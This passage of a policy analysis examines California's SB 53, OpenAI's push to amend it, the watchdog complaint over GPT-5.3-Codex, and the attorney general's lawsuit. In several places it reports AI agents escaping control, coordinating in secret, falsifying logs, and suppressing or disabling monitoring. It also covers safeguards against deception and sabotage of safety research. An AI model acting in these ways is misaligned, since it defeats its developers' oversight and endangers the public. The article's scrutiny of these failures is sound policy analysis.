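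Tara Gallegos, Newsom's spokesperson, responded to criticism of the veto by pointing to SB 53, which she said was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the annual review the law requires, first due by January 1, 2027, is limited to the definitions that determine which companies are covered. It does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, so closing the gap that the July attack exposed would take a new bill.

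### Why did OpenAI ask?

OpenAI described its support for SB 53 as part of an effort to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry". This is believable because OpenAI had failed to monitor models under evaluation, and it asked for a law that would make every covered company monitor them. It had also begun adding such safeguards itself, and Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted the company as saying that better security for training and evaluation had come at "great cost and delays to frontier research".

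Those costs also give OpenAI a commercial reason to want a law. A company that slows down alone loses ground to competitors, so it benefits if everyone has to take the same precautions. The Next Web, citing Business Insider, quoted a Google DeepMind employee who asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" This commercial motive is compatible with a sincere concern for safety and is a common reason to regulate an industry.

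A second explanation is that OpenAI wanted to reassure regulators and investors. The timing is consistent with this. In August a coalition of state attorneys general told the company to stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that the testing was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI was also preparing to release Astra, a model that had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattack capability. Asking for regulation let OpenAI present itself as part of the solution. Business Insider's Pranav Dixit was more cynical about the company's public caution. He thought it let OpenAI advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down.

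A third possible motive is raising rivals' costs. Darren Kimura expressed this worry when he said the new rules could become a regulatory "moat" around established companies, though he added that they might also be necessary.

SB 53's thresholds count against much of this. If lawmakers applied the monitoring duty only to large frontier developers, as they did the law's heaviest duties, it would fall on companies such as Google and Anthropic, which can afford it. Startups that only build products on another company's model would be exempt, as would those that train their own models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

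The new duties would protect large companies from competition if lawmakers instead put them in SB 53's section on incident reports, which applies to every frontier developer regardless of revenue. A startup that trained one very large model would then need monitoring staff and systems before it had much income. It is unclear from published accounts of OpenAI's request whether the company meant every frontier developer or only the larger ones. Lehane's September post suggests the larger ones, since he wrote that federal safety requirements should apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and not to startups.

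That would also be consistent with the company's 2025 argument for sparing small firms. Kimura's worry is a good reason for lawmakers to keep the revenue threshold in any amendment, but it does not show that OpenAI wanted to remove it. OpenAI did abandon its 2025 request that large developers, including itself, be free of state requirements.

OpenAI could have had all of these motives at once. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, complained in the Guardian that companies cannot condemn an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails", and noted that some of those now asking for rules had tried less than a year earlier to overturn most state AI laws. Whether OpenAI lobbies for the amendment in 2027 will be a better test of its sincerity, because legislators will have time to pass it and the news coverage will have moved on.

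### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that OpenAI had broken SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are and sets safeguards for each level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, said the company had released the model without safeguards the framework required.

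The group said the missing safeguards were those meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI replied that it needed them only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in its tests, and that its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. Nolan (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

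OpenAI's reply has two weak points. First, the company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on tests it believed could serve as proxies. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This makes it harder to accept a confident denial that GPT-5.3-Codex had crossed OpenAI's threshold, though it doesn't prove that the model had.

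The second is the wording. Calvin read the documents and wrote that they did not look ambiguous to him. If he is right, the safety report changed the framework instead of clarifying it, and OpenAI had 30 days to publish the modified version with a justification. The law separately punishes a company that fails to comply with its own framework, for example by releasing a model in breach of the old version.

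If the wording really was ambiguous, a court would have to decide what it meant. SB 53 requires courts to interpret the law liberally to serve its purposes, but it doesn't specify how to read a company's own promises. Its good-faith defense covers misleading statements but not breaches of a framework. This gives developers a reason to write vaguely, because a more precise framework makes it easier for the attorney general to show a breach.

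The potential fine was small. Nolan wrote that penalties could reach millions of dollars, but under the law's cap that would require several violations from one release. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the case "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It has announced no penalty. The July incident involved later models, so it does not show that the complaint was right. But the disputed safeguards were meant to prevent this sort of problem, in which agents coordinate in secret and falsify their logs.

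### Which of OpenAI's promises are binding?

SB 53 makes a company's framework enforceable, so it matters whether OpenAI puts a commitment in its framework or elsewhere. The Preparedness Framework can limit internal work on the most capable models as well as releases. When Astra reached the "critical" threshold, OpenAI paused some internal work on it until stronger security controls were in place. Lehane wrote that the framework requires the company to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard.

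After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced further measures. It began monitoring everything Astra does during a task, including its written reasoning, and required a test of whether the model behaves as intended before using it more widely inside the company. It also said it was developing a separate framework for reporting consequential cases of misalignment, in which a model pursues a goal in ways that violate its developer's intentions or limits. Lehane called this "a company-led effort" that he hoped would inform federal policy.

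The attorney general can seek a penalty if OpenAI includes these measures in the framework it publishes under SB 53 and then fails to carry them out. If the measures appear only in blog posts, OpenAI can drop them without publishing a justification, and the law would apply mainly through its ban on misleading statements. Moving the new monitoring rules into the framework would have given California part of what OpenAI asked for in August without new legislation, though only for OpenAI.

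### California's lawsuit

In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and on September 30 he served OpenAI with a subpoena. He said his department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco.

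The lawsuit does not rest on SB 53. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws in its caption, the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, and does not mention SB 53 in its opening paragraphs. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered people by testing models it knew were dangerous without proper oversight. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

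The older laws have practical advantages for the state. Its emergency office had said that the break-in was not reportable, which would have undermined a claim that OpenAI failed to report it. SB 53 also allows only fines for developers' conduct, while Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The Unfair Competition Law's penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), so it would take 400 violations to match one maximum fine under SB 53. The court orders probably matter more to the state than the money.

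SB 53 could still become relevant, because California courts let plaintiffs use the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices, to challenge violations of other statutes. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which would also violate SB 53's central duty if those policies were part of its published framework. OpenAI could not easily argue that SB 53 displaced the older laws, because its duties are cumulative and do not limit existing remedies.

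OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The incidents at Anthropic and Meta support his first point, but they don't bear on the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own precautions. The independent study was also limited. At OpenAI's request, METR and its partner Redwood Research agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were or how it handled the incident. They could look at only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had detected irregularities in May.

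According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Withholding the others did not in itself violate SB 53, because the law does not require developers to tell the public about incidents.

One episode may fall under the law's fourth category, which covers models that use deception to subvert their developer's monitoring. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This apparently did not happen in a test designed to elicit deception, which the category would exclude. The episode would qualify if the agents used deception and their conduct showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. In that case, OpenAI had 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services. The public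 cannot check whether it did, and the Office's first yearly summary, due on January 1, 2027, will not name companies.
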